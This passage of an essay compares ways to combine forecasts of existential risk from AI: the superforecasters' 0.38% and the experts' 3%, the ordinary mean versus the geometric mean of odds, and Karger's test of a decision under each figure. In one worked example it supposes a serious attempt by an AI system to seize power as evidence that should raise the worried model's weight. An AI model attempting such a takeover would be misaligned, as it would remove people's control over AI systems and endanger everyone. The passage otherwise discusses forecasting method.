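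Participants in the tournament had read the other teams' forecasts before they gave their final answers. If the superforecasters' 0.38% already takes the experts' opinions into account, a reader who averages it with the experts' 3% counts the experts twice. If the superforecasters mostly ignored the experts, there is less double counting, but then they weren't very good at learning from other people. To avoid double counting, Alexander suggested that people act on a figure that takes account of others' opinions but keep their own estimate separate. Few people who publish forecasts of AI risk distinguish between the two.

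The third problem arises when groups have different models of the world, as the sceptics and the worried participants did in the 2023 study. Hardly anyone in either group would defend a figure midway between the two groups' forecasts.

For someone who can't tell which model is right but needs a single number, the ordinary mean is a better choice than the geometric mean of odds. In 10,000 imaginary worlds, half with a 25% risk of disaster and half with a 0.38% risk, about 1,250 of the first half and 19 of the second would end in disaster, a total of 12.7%. The geometric mean of odds would predict only about 340 disasters. *Dissolving AI risk*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the geometric mean for a similar problem. It gives a 33.2% chance that the world's risk of losing control of AI is below 1% and a 7.6% chance that it is above 35%, and reports a headline risk of about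 1.6%. A commenter questioned whether the geometric mean over possible worlds is the correct probability, and the example above suggests that this was a reasonable question.

Even with the ordinary mean, the reader should remember the two models behind the number. Suppose they begin with equal confidence in both and then see something four times as likely under the worried model, such as a serious attempt by an AI system to seize power. They should now give that model 80%, and the average becomes

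0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.0038 = 0.201,

or 20.1%. Someone who had kept only the 12.7% wouldn't know how far to move.

### Judging the arguments alone

Dickens kept his own estimate of a 50% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 because he found every combined forecast of existential risk suspect, and some differed by more than a factor of ten. He called his numbers poorly thought out and said he only weakly endorsed them. He felt better about Toby Ord's estimates than about those of any platform or survey, but Ord put the risk from AI at about 10%.

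The best defence of this approach is that the other rules need a reliable group to follow, and there may not be one. The commentator Richard Hanania says in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that non-experts can generally trust a consensus, but that AI researchers don't have one. In the survey he cites, a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor add that averaging forecasts won't help if most forecasters share the same biases.

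The weakness in trusting one's own judgment of the arguments is that people who reject experts nearly always believe they have judged the arguments better. When the tournament's results came out far below his own estimate, Alexander said that he wishes people who deny the moon landings would defer to experts, and that it would be hypocritical to exempt himself. But deferring also felt wrong to him, because McCluskey's account suggested that the superforecasters had made some arguments Alexander already found weak. He compromised by lowering his figure only as far as he could honestly believe. Someone who denies the moon landings would also call the experts' arguments weak, so finding them weak isn't much evidence by itself.

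A reader can also easily choose a rule after seeing which answer it gives. Rodriguez told Karger that before the tournament she would have expected to trust the superforecasters. When their figures came out lower than her own, she wanted to give more weight to the experts, and she said this made her suspicious of herself. Readers can partly guard against this by deciding how much weight to give each group before looking at the estimates.

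Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these estimates, and they added in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that the newer ones were no more rigorous. Cotra is much more worried about AI than they are but has some sympathy for their position. She expects that if governments relied less on established science, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful rules for AI.

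But she thinks that waiting for scientific proof could be fatal, because AI is changing faster than researchers can study it. She cites a METR trial that found early 2025 AI tools made programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to repeat it with late 2025 tools, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI. She hopes that scientists can still reach enough agreement in time to support serious technical standards. Until they do, people who reject every estimate still have to decide how cautious to be, which in practice means acting on their own guess.

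### Karger's answer

When Rodriguez asked Karger which group he trusted more, Karger declined to choose. He said he had strong beliefs about these risks, which the results had hardly changed. He also rejected the usual compromise of giving each group some weight, because the true figure could lie outside the range of both. Even the superforecasters' figure could be far too high, since people may be unable to tell a risk of 1% from one of one in a million. The experts' figure could also be too low, since the most worried experts may not have taken part.

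He advised working through the decision with each group's figure to see whether the answer changes. Suppose a programme would cut the risk of AI extinction by a tenth, and a government values each life at $10 million. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the programme would avoid about 3 million expected deaths at the superforecasters' 0.38%, worth $30 trillion. At the AI experts' 3%, it would avoid 24 million, worth $240 trillion. If the programme costs $1 billion, it is easily worth paying for on either figure, and the government doesn't need to decide whom to trust. If it costs $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, it is worth paying for only if the experts are right.

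The ratio between the two estimates matters in this calculation because the benefit is proportional to the risk. Karger pointed out that the absolute level of risk matters more for other decisions. For example, a government that wants to keep the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5% would need to reduce the risk if the experts' 12% estimate is right, but not if the superforecasters' 2% is.

The test works well for cheap precautions, which are worthwhile under nearly any published forecast. One of Hanania's readers similarly said that a 2% chance of extinction should prompt much the same response as a 17% chance. The test is less helpful for expensive measures, such as stopping the development of advanced AI for years, because it only shows that the choice of forecaster matters. Karger thinks that people in this position should be less confident in their conclusion.

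Another of Hanania's readers noted that some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to ban or restrict the most dangerous systems. Their low estimates would then depend partly on a policy that the government is still considering. To apply Karger's test to a new law, a reader would need forecasts that assume the law doesn't pass. Neither the tournament's headline question nor Samotsvety's survey included that assumption.
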